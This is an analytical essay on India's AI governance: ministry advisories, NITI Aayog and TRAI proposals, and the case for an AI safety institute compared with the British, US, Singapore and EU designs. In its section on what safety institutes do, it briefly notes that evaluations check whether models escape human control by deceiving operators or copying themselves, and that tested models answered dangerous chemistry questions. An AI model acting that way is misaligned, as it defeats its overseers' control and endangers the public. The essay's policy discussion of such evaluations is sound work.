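# India's AI governance in 2024 and the place of an AI safety institute

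## Who makes AI policy in India, and what an AI safety institute is

India had no law on artificial intelligence in 2024. Instead, several ministries, regulators and advisory bodies issued documents about AI, whose legal force varied widely. A company could lose its legal immunity by ignoring some of them, but faced no consequences for ignoring others. Late in the year the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the central ministry that leads on AI policy, began consulting on creating an AI safety institute. Such an institute is a state-backed technical organisation that tests AI systems and studies their risks, usually without the power to enforce rules. Britain opened the first one in November 2023.

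The lack of a law was mostly deliberate. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering one. But at around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, drew on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. It found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the time being. The interviewees disagreed about how new the risks were, how far existing law could deal with them, and whether companies could regulate themselves. None of the industry representatives interviewed wanted a standalone AI law, but one group of lawyers did.

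### The instruments, from an Act to a policy paper

Indian policy on AI comes in six forms. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Parliament | Parliament | The penalties that the Act lays down |
| Rules under an Act | The central government, usually through the ministry in charge, within the powers that the Act grants | The consequences that the Act attaches to a breach |
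| Regulator's direction | A sector regulator, for the firms it supervises | Fines or limits on the firm's business, depending on the regulator |
| Ministry advisory | A ministry, by letter to companies | Nothing directly, though the ministry may allege a breach of the underlying rules |
| Guideline | Any ministry or agency | Nothing, unless a rule, licence or contract makes it compulsory |
| Policy paper | Any public body, including those without powers | Nothing |

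A document's title does not reliably show where it belongs in this table. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules, have "guidelines" in their name but are the most important binding text for online platforms. The government made them under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act), and they bind intermediaries, which are services that store or transmit information for others, such as social media platforms. An intermediary normally has safe harbour, which is immunity for what its users post. If it neglects its duties under the rules, for example by failing to act quickly against deepfakes, it loses that immunity under section 79 of the Act and can be prosecuted under any other law that applies.

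In July 2024, members of Parliament asked what the government was doing to regulate AI. MeitY's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed these rules first and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 second. Neither text is specific to AI, and the government had not yet brought the Act into force, so even the measures in the top row of the table had less effect in practice than they appear to.

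An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies how it expects them to comply with existing rules. On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent platforms an advisory that went further and told them to obtain government permission before deploying certain AI models. The law firm JSA reports in *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* that two ministers then confirmed that the advisory was not binding, and that Indian courts have repeatedly held that advisories do not bind. JSA also doubted that MeitY had the authority to send it, since the IT Rules provide for guidance to publishers and it is unclear whether that covers AI governance.

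However, CeRAI's newsletter article *Beyond the AI Advisory* pointed out that the ministry's letter asked for "compliance with immediate effect" and warned of prosecution. *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, from the law firm Saraf and Partners, concluded that even the softer version that replaced the letter might be unenforceable in itself, but that officials plainly expected companies to obey. Both can be true. A court would punish a breach of the IT Rules, not of the letter, but a platform that ignores the letter risks losing its safe harbour if it has misread those rules, and few legal departments want to take that risk.

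### The bodies and their powers

The bodies that matter for AI fall under different ministries, and some of them have no powers at all.

- MeitY administers the IT Act, writes rules under it and sends advisories. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI spending programme that the Cabinet approved in March 2024.
- NITI Aayog is the central government's policy think tank. It publishes papers and advises, and it cannot make rules.
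- The Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) has an office that advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science and technology. The PSA chaired the government's Advisory Group on AI regulation, which could recommend rules but not make them.
- The Department of Telecommunications, in a separate ministry from MeitY, sets the terms on which telecom operators may do business.
- Sector regulators hold legal powers over one industry each. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) can direct and fine banks. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) can give directions to operators, but on licensing and wider policy it only makes recommendations to the government.
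- CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is the national cybersecurity agency and belongs to MeitY. Under the IT Act it can demand information from companies and give them binding directions. It also publishes ordinary advisories, including one of 27 November 2024 that lawyers, in Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, connected with the labelling of AI-generated content.
- The Bureau of Indian Standards writes national standards. Companies may follow them or not, unless the government makes a standard compulsory for a product.
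- The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the telecom department, writes standards for telecom equipment and oversees its testing.
- STQC, the Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification directorate, is MeitY's own testing arm. It runs laboratories and issues certificates for software and electronics, and has no regulatory powers over the companies that make them.

India already had public bodies that tested products and wrote standards, but none was specifically responsible for examining advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, as safety institutes are in other countries. A new institute would have to borrow from these bodies' laboratories and staff or duplicate them.

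No single body was clearly in charge of AI policy. MeitY favoured a "light touch". One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence, and another complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI risks. Both officials were anonymous, and officials have reasons to shift blame for an unpopular advisory. Still, their remarks fit the public record, which shows that MeitY issued a demand and then withdrew it. Mohanty and Sahu also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence, because both work across agencies. There was no formal answer to the coordination problem until MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) provided for an AI Governance Group alongside the safety institute.

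### What a safety institute does

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, is the fullest early description of what such a body does. It gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to share information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The evaluations would examine whether a model helps people do harm (with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example), how it affects society, how well its safeguards hold up, and whether it tends to escape human control, such as by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

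Britain argued that the state should test AI models even though companies already test their own, because outsiders could not verify the companies' results, no common standard of testing existed, and some tests require secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. The institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies were to share information with it voluntarily.

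An American example from October 2026 shows what an evaluation can involve. Scale AI, working with the US counterpart of the British institute, built a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and tried it on roughly 30 leading models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were right about half the time and the best about two thirds of the time. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's head of policy stressed that the questions had to stay secret, because models learn tests that circulate widely, and that deciding what to do about the results was the government's job.

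### Bletchley and Seoul

AI safety institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies had only briefed officials about the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. At Bletchley, the participating companies agreed to independent testing.

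India was one of the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Mohanty and Bharadwaj count the declaration as an endorsement of safety institutes, which slightly overstates it. The governments agreed to work on testing tools, public-sector expertise and a research network, but the text does not mention institutes. Institutes came up in a smaller session on 2 November, where ten countries and the EU met ten AI organisations to discuss testing models before and after release, and where Britain launched its own institute. The UK government's record of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list India among the participants.

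Much the same thing happened at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts that came out of it:

- In the Seoul Declaration, leaders backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes and to link them. India did not sign.
- In the Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration, the same leaders set out their ambition for an international network, with shared research and jointly built evaluations. India did not sign this either.
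- In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed the "unique role" of safety institutes in international cooperation. India joined this one.

The ten countries and the EU that backed the first two texts are the same ones that attended the closed session at Bletchley. India therefore belonged to the larger group that approved of safety institutes, but not to the smaller group that planned to connect them. The statement India joined did not require countries to build anything. Ministers planned to share good practice and test data through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and India could have offered STQC as one of these other institutions. They also recognised a need for testing methods that allow for cultural and linguistic diversity, which is important for a country with 22 scheduled languages.

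A month after the Seoul summit, Mohanty and Bharadwaj concluded that India should discuss having its own institute, partly to keep its place in these talks before the next summit in France. The argument is sensible but weaker than it might seem, because India had attended both summits without an institute. It stood to gain entry to the network rather than a seat at the summits.

### Four foreign designs

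Indian writers in 2024 had four models to compare.

Britain put its institute inside the government department responsible for science and technology, which gave it public money and direct access to ministers. By June 2024 it had tested five models but still had no regulatory powers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), and it now belongs to the Cabinet Office. In October 2026 its scientists were evaluating the newest models and helping to plan for incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

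The United States placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency whose standards are voluntary for private companies. The institute was later renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. At the time of the report, the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked informally to report to a White House office.

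Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. This is the obvious design to copy for a government that has many technical institutes and little spare money for a new one.

The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, does the research and coordination of a safety institute and also helps enforce the EU AI Act. This role allows it to investigate infringements, request information from model providers, review their models and apply sanctions (Sridhar, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*).

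After reports that the planned Indian institute would have no such powers, Sridhar, an academic at a law school in Chennai, wrote that this was a mistake. Sridhar argued that voluntary standards let companies choose the ones that suit them and give the public no say. As evidence, Sridhar cited India's light-touch approach to data protection, under which breaches kept recurring and their average cost rose. Mohanty and Bharadwaj saw an advantage in a similar arrangement. They thought companies would probably support an institute because national skill in testing could help hold off burdensome regulation.

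The data-breach comparison is fairly weak, since breaches grow costlier for many reasons and India's data protection Act was not yet in force. Sridhar's stronger point is that no Indian regulator was working on AI enforcement, so a voluntary institute might be the only guiding body for some time. The British institute, by contrast, was meant to supplement regulators who were already applying AI principles in their own fields. Still, the European design was not a realistic option for India in 2024. The AI Office can impose sanctions because it has an EU law to enforce, and India had no such law and no settled plan to write one.

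## The first policy papers, 2018 to 2022

When MeitY began consulting on a safety institute, the Indian government had been publishing papers about AI for six years. None of the papers was binding, but they contained the first Indian plans for public bodies to guide or supervise AI. In 2020, NITI Aayog proposed a national oversight body that would have had some of the functions of a safety institute, but not the most important one, testing.

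### The commerce ministry's task force and MeitY's committees

The Ministry of Commerce and Industry acted first, setting up a task force in August 2017 on how AI could transform the economy. It was led by V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, noted that only two of the 18 members were women and that civil society was largely missing.

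The task force reported on 19 January 2018, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). Its main institutional recommendation was a National Artificial Intelligence Mission, an agency shared between ministries that would coordinate AI work across the country. Kamakoti (2018), in *Accelerating India's Economic Transformation*, a set of slides for a talk in Shimla, put the seed money at Rs 1,200 crore (12 billion rupees) over five years. The mission the Cabinet approved in 2024 received more than eight times as much. Under Kamakoti's plan, the agency would have chosen projects of national importance, run competitions and overseen centres of excellence with a general test bed for AI. Kamakoti also wanted AI systems to explain their behaviour and to be open to rigorous audit, including of how they learn, but did not specify in the slides who would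 audit them.

Safety was a small part of all this. Reddy (2018), writing in the newspaper Mint, found that the task force had mainly tried to identify where AI would most benefit the state, the economy and citizens. It settled on ten fields, from manufacturing to national security. In one of Kamakoti's examples, a system would count the phones connected to each of 6,000 mobile towers every ten minutes, learn the usual number for that kind of day, and flag any tower where a crowd was forming. The counts contain no names, but the slides show a crowd moving across a map of the city without discussing the privacy of the people in it.

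MeitY meanwhile set up four committees to prepare a policy framework, and their reports came out in 2019. SCC Online's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has released 4 Artificial Intelligence Committees* lists their subjects.

- Committee A dealt with platforms and data. It recommended a National AI Resource Platform, an open hub for sharing data, tools and literature, according to Chronicle India's *Committee on Platforms and Data for AI*.
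- Committee B wanted a national mission in each of many sectors, with technical contests attached, as Chronicle India's *Committee on Leveraging AI for identifying National Missions in Key Sectors* summarises it.
- Committee C covered technological capabilities, policy measures and the retraining of workers.
- Committee D covered cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics. Chronicle India's *Committee on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues* reports that it called for research into new kinds of vulnerability in AI applications, contests to find teams worth supporting, and infrastructure for making data anonymous.

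Committee D came closest to the subject matter of a safety institute, but it focused on attacks on AI systems and on using AI to defend against attacks, which is ordinary cybersecurity extended to a new kind of software. A safety institute also examines what a model can do when nobody has tampered with it.

### NITI Aayog's national strategy

On 8 February 2018, twenty days after the commerce task force reported, the government's most senior civil servants met and gave NITI Aayog the job of writing a national AI strategy. In that year's budget speech, the Finance Minister also asked it to establish a national AI programme. Three parts of the government were therefore planning for AI at once, and OpenGov Asia described all three efforts in its report on the task force.

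NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper with the slogan "AI for All", on 4 June 2018. It argued that companies adopt AI where it is profitable, so the state should lead where the benefits to society are larger than the profits. Indian farming, for example, needs several kinds of technology and coordination between many parties, which private investment alone might not provide. On this basis NITI Aayog chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. It accepted that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own. It planned to benefit from starting late by adapting existing technology to Indian needs, then to offer the results to other developing countries.

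The strategy proposed two kinds of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research at leading universities, for Rs 50 crore to Rs 100 crore each. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led by industry, would turn research into products for the five sectors, with seed money of Rs 200 crore to Rs 500 crore each over five years. Both would use a shared computing platform called AIRAWAT. NITI Aayog suggested explainable AI as one of the subjects for the COREs, and elsewhere encouraged India to join international research on "Safety-Critical AI". The centres could therefore have done some of the research that a safety institute does.

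NITI Aayog proposed a consortium of ethics councils, one at each new research centre, to define standard practice and monitor whether the centres followed it. It suggested OpenAI's charter as the model. The councils would have covered only these centres, so a bank or hospital that bought its AI from anyone else would not have dealt with them.

The strategy also included a possible supervisor with a broader remit, the Centre for Studies on Technological Sustainability, but NITI Aayog described it in two ways. In the chapter on research, the centre would study prices, affordability and market penetration, and encourage international collaboration. The list of government actions near the end adds ethics, privacy and legal questions. Probably nobody had yet thought much about who would do this work.

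NITI Aayog's ideas about liability were more developed. It compared AI with aviation, which became safe because investigators studied every accident and changed what had gone wrong. Debate about AI should likewise move from who pays to which component failed. Its possible legal framework had four parts:

1. A developer would be liable for negligence, and not automatically for any damage its software caused.
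2. A developer that had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve its product would have a safe harbour, which would remove or limit its liability.
3. Where several parties contributed to the harm, each would pay in proportion to its share.
4. Nobody could sue over speculative damage or fear of future damage.

This arrangement is fairly generous to companies, because a person harmed by an opaque system would have to show carelessness inside it. But the safe harbour would also give companies a reason to test their systems, and the strategy does not assign anyone to decide how much testing would be enough. A technical institute would have been well suited to that task, even without powers of its own, because courts could have used its testing methods as a standard.

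### The oversight body proposed in 2020

In 2020 NITI Aayog returned to the subject with two drafts, both slide decks. The first, its *Working Document* (2020) on principles for responsible AI, went to an expert consultation in July. The World Economic Forum (2020), which was supporting the work, reported in August that NITI Aayog was still exploring how to enforce the principles. The second, its *Working Document* (2020) on enforcement, followed in November and proposed an oversight body, the Council for Ethics and Technology. NITI Aayog attributed the idea of such a body to its 2018 strategy, although the strategy's list of government actions does not include one.

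The draft started from the premise that risk depends on use. Face recognition is fairly harmless when it unlocks a phone, but it can also be used for surveillance. The main danger is a crash for a self-driving car and discrimination for a lending algorithm. NITI Aayog concluded that existing regulators, who know their sectors, were best placed to enforce any rules, while the Council would only advise.

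It would have had seven functions:

1. Keep the national principles for responsible AI up to date.
2. Research the technical, legal, policy and social issues that AI raises.
3. Clarify what responsible behaviour means in practice, through standards, guidelines and benchmarks.
4. Improve access to data and to tools for responsible AI.
5. Educate officials, companies, universities and the public.
6. Coordinate the sector regulators, and find gaps and contradictions between their policies.
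7. Represent India and other emerging economies in international discussions.

The Council that NITI Aayog proposed would have included experts in computer science, law, the humanities and the sectors concerned, along with representatives of civil society, industry and standards bodies. This was a broader group than the commerce task force. NITI Aayog cited Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and an eleven-member advisory council in Singapore as models. It wanted the Council to have dedicated resources for each function, but did not specify its size or budget, who would appoint it or which ministry would house it.

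The founding paper of the British safety institute, published three years later, includes several of these functions, namely research, information-sharing and international work. The main difference is that the British institute tests AI systems itself, whereas the Indian Council would have helped set benchmarks for others to apply. For high-risk uses, NITI Aayog proposed that companies either declare their own compliance or submit to an independent audit, depending on the level of risk.

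This difference follows from the draft's premise that risk lies in how AI is used. On that premise, the things to check are particular products, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's lending software, and health and banking regulators are sensible choices to check them. A safety institute examines a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on a use, because a model that can help with a cyberattack keeps that ability in any product built on it, and no sector regulator would naturally look for it. NITI Aayog can hardly be blamed for missing this in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, but the Council was therefore closer to an ethics commission with a coordinating role than to an early safety institute.

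The draft gave more practical influence to ethics committees, one in each public agency that bought or built an AI system. The committee would be accountable for the system's adherence to the principles from development through operation. It would weigh potential harm against benefits, recommend whether to approve the system, and decide how much review it needed, including whether to bring in outside auditors. It would also make sure that people could complain about the system's decisions and that whistleblowers were protected. NITI Aayog wanted members without conflicts of interest, including a data scientist, a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone from the community that the system would affect. However, the member secretary, who would run the review procedures, had to come from the agency itself and would often be reviewing a system that their own superiors wanted to buy.

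Private companies would mostly regulate themselves at first. Only high-risk uses, which the draft defined as those that could significantly harm individuals, might face compulsory requirements. The Council would define these uses with regulators and experts, and NITI Aayog asked the public how to identify them. The scheme was weak because the Council was only advisory and could not make anyone comply. Where a strong regulator existed, as in finance, it could make the Council's advice binding. Software for screening job applicants had no comparable regulator, so advice about it would probably not have become binding.

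Civil society groups criticised both the draft and the consultation. SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation, objected that the original deadline of 15 December gave people less than the 30 days that government policy requires for consultation on legislation, and that NITI Aayog should have published a full document instead of a set of slides. NITI Aayog later extended the deadline to 15 January 2021. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Going beyond hashtags* questioned the extent of the oversight body's role and asked for robust regulation of private companies and restrictions on certain uses of AI. By contrast, BSA, a trade association whose members include large software companies, found the document broadly in line with its own recommendations.

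### Seven principles and an airport

NITI Aayog published its finished paper on principles in February 2021. It set out seven:

1. Safety and reliability
2. Equality
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. Privacy and security
5. Transparency
6. Accountability
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values

Many AI ethics codes list similar principles, but NITI Aayog was distinctive in grounding its own in the Indian Constitution. The Constitution makes equality and freedom from discrimination fundamental rights, and the Supreme Court has recognised privacy as another. NITI Aayog also appealed to "constitutional morality", the idea that public institutions should act on the Constitution's values even when the majority disagrees.

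This gave the principles a stronger justification than a company's code of ethics, but no additional legal force. People could already go to court if the state violated their fundamental rights, and the paper created no new remedy. Those rights also mainly restrain the state, so they offered little help to a person with a complaint against a private lender's algorithm.

A second paper, in August 2021, covered how to put the principles into practice. NITI Aayog also recommended a database of AI incidents that year, echoing its earlier comparison with air accidents. A government expert panel made a similar recommendation in January 2025, according to a press report that SFIT Library (2025) reproduced.

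In November 2022 NITI Aayog tested the principles on facial recognition, using DigiYatra as its case study. At airport checkpoints, DigiYatra matches passengers' faces with a camera instead of repeatedly checking their documents. The principle of privacy and security raises the question of whether passengers really consent. According to *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), a critical review of Indian policy, NITI Aayog reasoned that consent is compromised when people must enrol their biometric data to obtain a public service.

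For DigiYatra, this means the ordinary queue matters as much as the camera. A passenger who can show a boarding pass at a staffed gate without much delay has a real choice about using the camera. If the airport closes most of the staffed gates, or employees steer everyone towards the cameras, the passenger may still tick a box but has little choice. A reviewer would therefore have to visit the airport and watch what happens, because the problem would not show up in the software or the written policy. The same principle would cover what data the operator keeps, for how long, and whether it uses the data for anything other than boarding.

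NITI Aayog was stricter about facial recognition by the state. It held that mass surveillance threatens people's constitutional right to control information about themselves, and that state action must pass three tests. A law must authorise the action (legality), the state must need it for its purpose (necessity), and the intrusion must not be excessive for what it achieves (proportionality). These tests are demanding, but NITI Aayog could not make a police force apply them. *India's AI Policy Landscape* points out that neither the IT Act nor the data protection Act has special rules for biometric processing by the police. Someone who objects to a surveillance system still has to challenge it in a High Court after the fact.

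### What became of the papers

NITI Aayog cannot make rules, so the papers needed a ministry or regulator to give them force, and none did. NITI Aayog did not fully commit to them either. It deliberately left execution and total cost out of the 2018 strategy, and both 2020 drafts carried a notice that they did not necessarily reflect its views.

NITI Aayog's enforcement draft suggested making standards for priority uses compulsory in public procurement. Contracts would then have bound every company that sold such systems to the government to meet those standards. This was probably the most practical idea in the series, since the state is a large customer and can set conditions without Parliament. Yet in 2026, according to *India's AI Policy Landscape*, public agencies still relied on vendors' own assurances about safety and bias.

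The proposals for building AI fared much better than those for overseeing it. SFLC.in's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* records that when the strategy came out, NITI Aayog's chief executive promised a task force to implement it quickly. Progress was slower than promised, but the proposals for centres of excellence, shared data and public computing power reappeared in a 2023 report for MeitY and then in the IndiaAI Mission. Parliament also passed a data protection law in 2023, as the strategy had urged. The government never created the Council for Ethics and Technology. In 2023 the telecom regulator separately proposed a national AI authority, this time backed by a regulator's experience.

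By then the lead on AI had passed from NITI Aayog to MeitY. The change was gradual. Nandi (2025), a researcher at the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, describes it as a continuous development in which the 2018 strategy set the direction and MeitY's committees and working groups supplied the detail. The decisive steps came in late 2023. On 13 October, the minister of state for information technology announced that seven working groups had submitted their report on India's AI strategy, with plans for a national dataset platform and for computing infrastructure built with private companies (Das, 2023, *IT min to support development of data for AI models*). On 9 November, MeitY formed the expert subcommittee that would write the government's report on AI governance. The IndiaAI Mission, also under MeitY, followed four months later.

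This outcome was likely because NITI Aayog could only publish advice, and ministers needed a body that could act within days once deepfakes and chatbots became a political problem.

NITI Aayog's vocabulary outlasted its leadership. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) describe "AI for All" as also the fundamental principle of the 2024 mission, and argue that it has left India with too little interest in extreme risks, such as terrorists using AI to design pathogens. The criticism fits the early papers, which discussed bias, privacy and access at length but hardly mentioned catastrophic misuse. The seven principles of 2021 had less influence. In 2025 the government adopted seven principles for AI governance, but it adapted them from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India.

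## The telecom regulator's proposed AI authority and other sector rules

In July 2023 TRAI, the telecom regulator, recommended that the government immediately set up a statutory regulator for AI, with powers over every sector from banking to health. This went much further than the advisory council NITI Aayog had proposed in 2020. The government did not act on TRAI's recommendation, and India's AI rules have instead come from sector regulators and technical agencies.

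### From phone networks to every sector

In June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications had asked TRAI a much narrower question: how AI and big data could improve the quality of phone service, the management of radio spectrum, and the security and reliability of networks. TRAI held an online conference in 2020, published a consultation paper in August 2022 with questions about all sectors, and received comments from 22 respondents. On 20 July 2023 TRAI (2023) sent its answer to the Secretary of the Ministry of Communications, which is not responsible for hospitals or banks.

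TRAI's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) explain why the regulator went so far beyond telecoms. AI also affects health, finance, transport and farming, so TRAI thought it could not design a framework for telecoms in isolation. It also argued that many risks fall outside every existing regulator's jurisdiction, and gave biased algorithms and "existential risks from future super-intelligence" as examples. It doubted that companies could regulate themselves, because the government cannot directly enforce voluntary promises and has trouble checking whether companies keep them. TRAI quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2020 that he did not think any industry had ever successfully regulated itself entirely.

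The jurisdiction point is the strongest of these because it addresses the gap in NITI Aayog's 2020 scheme, which relied on sector regulators. TRAI classed employment as a high-risk use, so under its plan someone would have been responsible for software that screens job applicants.

TRAI also paid more attention to extreme risks than most Indian policy papers of the time did. It cited Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Three months before the Bletchley summit, it proposed that India help found a global agency for AI, and mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive had suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

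However, TRAI was partly seeking the role for itself. In November 2022 it had proposed a statutory council to promote the digitisation, sharing and monetisation of data. It now renamed this council the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI) and added AI regulation to its tasks. TRAI called for an independent authority, but then argued that too many statutory bodies cause confusion and that the government should amend the TRAI Act to give AIDAI's work to TRAI. The press release TRAI (2023) issued the same day does not mention this proposal.

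TRAI's interest in the outcome makes its plan less convincing, though it does not make its argument wrong. As a regulator of phone companies, TRAI had no obvious expertise in medical diagnosis or lending. The plan was also administratively awkward, because TRAI recommended that MeitY become the ministry in charge of AI, although TRAI reports to the Ministry of Communications.

### What the authority would have done

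TRAI listed 25 functions for the authority, in three groups:

- Six concerned making rules. The authority would write regulations on AI, decide which principles applied to which uses, and ensure that these principles applied from design through to later changes. It would also draft model ethical codes and a model governance framework for organisations. A final catch-all covered anything else that the orderly growth of AI or the protection of consumers required.
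- Twelve were "recommendatory". Eight of these were about data, such as a common framework for sharing government data with companies and universities. The other four included advice on how to enforce AI rules and on which laboratories should test AI products.
- Seven were other activities, including regulatory sandboxes (in which companies try out new products under supervision) and work with standards bodies, sector regulators and foreign governments.

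The authority could write binding regulations, but TRAI put enforcement among the subjects for recommendations, and none of the 25 functions is to inspect or fine companies. Unless an Act of Parliament added those powers, the authority would have depended on someone else to punish breaches of its rules.

TRAI also said little about how disagreements between AIDAI and a sector regulator would be resolved. If a bank used an algorithm to refuse loans, both AIDAI and the banking regulator, the RBI, would have had a claim to regulate it. TRAI said only that AIDAI "may" collaborate with sector regulators.

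A Multi Stakeholder Body would have advised the authority. It would have had up to sixteen members:

- one each from six government departments and ministries, covering telecoms, broadcasting, IT, industry, science and home affairs
- four from industry
- two from academic and research institutes
- one legal expert and one cybersecurity expert
- up to two other suitable people

Industry would have had twice as many seats as academia. TRAI reserved no seats for consumer groups, civil society, the health ministry or the RBI, although health care and credit were two of its main examples of high-risk uses. The two open seats could have gone to some of these groups, but not all. However, TRAI wanted the law to require the authority to consult openly on every regulatory decision and recommendation.

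Some companies preferred a much weaker arrangement. Reliance Jio, one of the largest mobile operators, wanted an advisory body to help sector regulators apply responsible AI principles to developers of high-risk systems. In its comments on the consultation paper, the company asked TRAI to delay its recommendations until that body and those principles existed (RJIL 2022). Jio's proposal resembles NITI Aayog's Council for Ethics and Technology and has the same weakness.

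### High-risk uses and chatbots

TRAI proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It worried that if every system had to meet the same requirements, many start-ups would be unable to comply. It therefore sorted uses into three levels:

1. High-risk uses affect people directly, for example in law enforcement, education, employment, credit and health care. They would have to meet compulsory requirements before deployment.
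2. Limited-risk uses, such as a chatbot, would have lighter duties, mainly to be transparent.
3. Uses with minimal or no risk would have few rules or none.

TRAI illustrated this with five principles drawn from the OECD's: inclusive growth, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. All five would apply to a high-risk use, such as a system dealing with public health, but only transparency would apply to a low-risk use, for which TRAI's example was again a chatbot. TRAI called the scheme "only suggestive" and left the details to the new authority.

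At the top level, TRAI wrote that companies must not deploy high-risk systems "without being fully sure that they are safe and ethical". Nobody can meet that standard, because testing cannot prove that a system has no faults. A regulator that applied it literally would have had to ban most medical AI. In practice, the regulator would have had to choose a tolerable level of error for each use, and TRAI did not propose a way to choose one.

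The bottom of the scale has a more serious problem, which NITI Aayog's draft shared, because a general-purpose model keeps its dangerous abilities whatever its official use. TRAI put chatbots in a lower category, which would have exempted such models from its safety and accountability principles unless someone built them into a high-risk product. That is hard to reconcile with TRAI's own reasons for wanting a regulator, which included future super-intelligence.

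### The government's response

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then MeitY's minister of state, had said the government would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm". Broadcast and CableSat contrasted this with TRAI's approach of sorting AI by use. The two approaches could overlap, since a high-risk use is one that could harm people. But TRAI's plan required companies to act before deploying a system and needed an authority to define the categories. Chandrasekhar mostly talked about platforms that harm Indian citizens, which MeitY could pursue under the IT Rules without a new law.

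In December 2024 Dola Sen, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government planned a dedicated AI regulator, and if not, why not. MeitY's reply, *Dedicated Regulatory Authority for AI* (2024), covers skills training, computing power, data laboratories and the IndiaAI Mission at length. It does not mention TRAI's proposal or any plan for a regulator, nor does it explain why there is no such plan. Sen also asked about laws on the ethical use of AI, and MeitY named none.

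In August 2025, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said the government was still reviewing the recommendations, according to The Tribune's *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*. The government therefore neither accepted nor openly rejected the authority in the first two years. This was probably because MeitY favoured light regulation and the plan would have given the most important powers over AI to another ministry's regulator.

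### How the authority compares with a safety institute

The proposed authority and a safety institute would have had very different strengths.

| | TRAI's proposed authority | Safety institute on the British model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new law or an amended TRAI Act | A government decision, with no new law |
| Power to make rules | Yes, binding regulations | None |
| Technical testing | Indirect, through accredited laboratories and sandboxes | Tests models itself |
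| Scope | AI uses in all sectors, and data policy | The most capable general-purpose models |

The legal basis mattered most for timing. The authority TRAI proposed could not begin until Parliament passed a law, and MeitY had no plan to introduce one. A ministry can open an institute as soon as it has staff and money, but the institute then has to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The authority could have required them to submit high-risk systems for testing.

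TRAI expected laboratories, not its proposed authority, to carry out the tests. Experts would write standards, a laboratory would test a product against them, and someone would issue a certificate as evidence that the product met them. Another body, which could be the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), would accredit the laboratory, confirming that it was competent. Health care, cars and other fields would have their own versions of this system, with their regulators involved. TRAI also wanted a list of trusted suppliers to help public bodies buy AI.

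Many respondents to the consultation opposed accreditation because they thought the technology was changing too quickly. One warned that a list of approved suppliers would keep start-ups out. Another suggested a voluntary mark like the ISI mark, which the Bureau of Indian Standards gives to products that meet its standards. Supporters thought a certificate would help buyers who could not judge the technology themselves.

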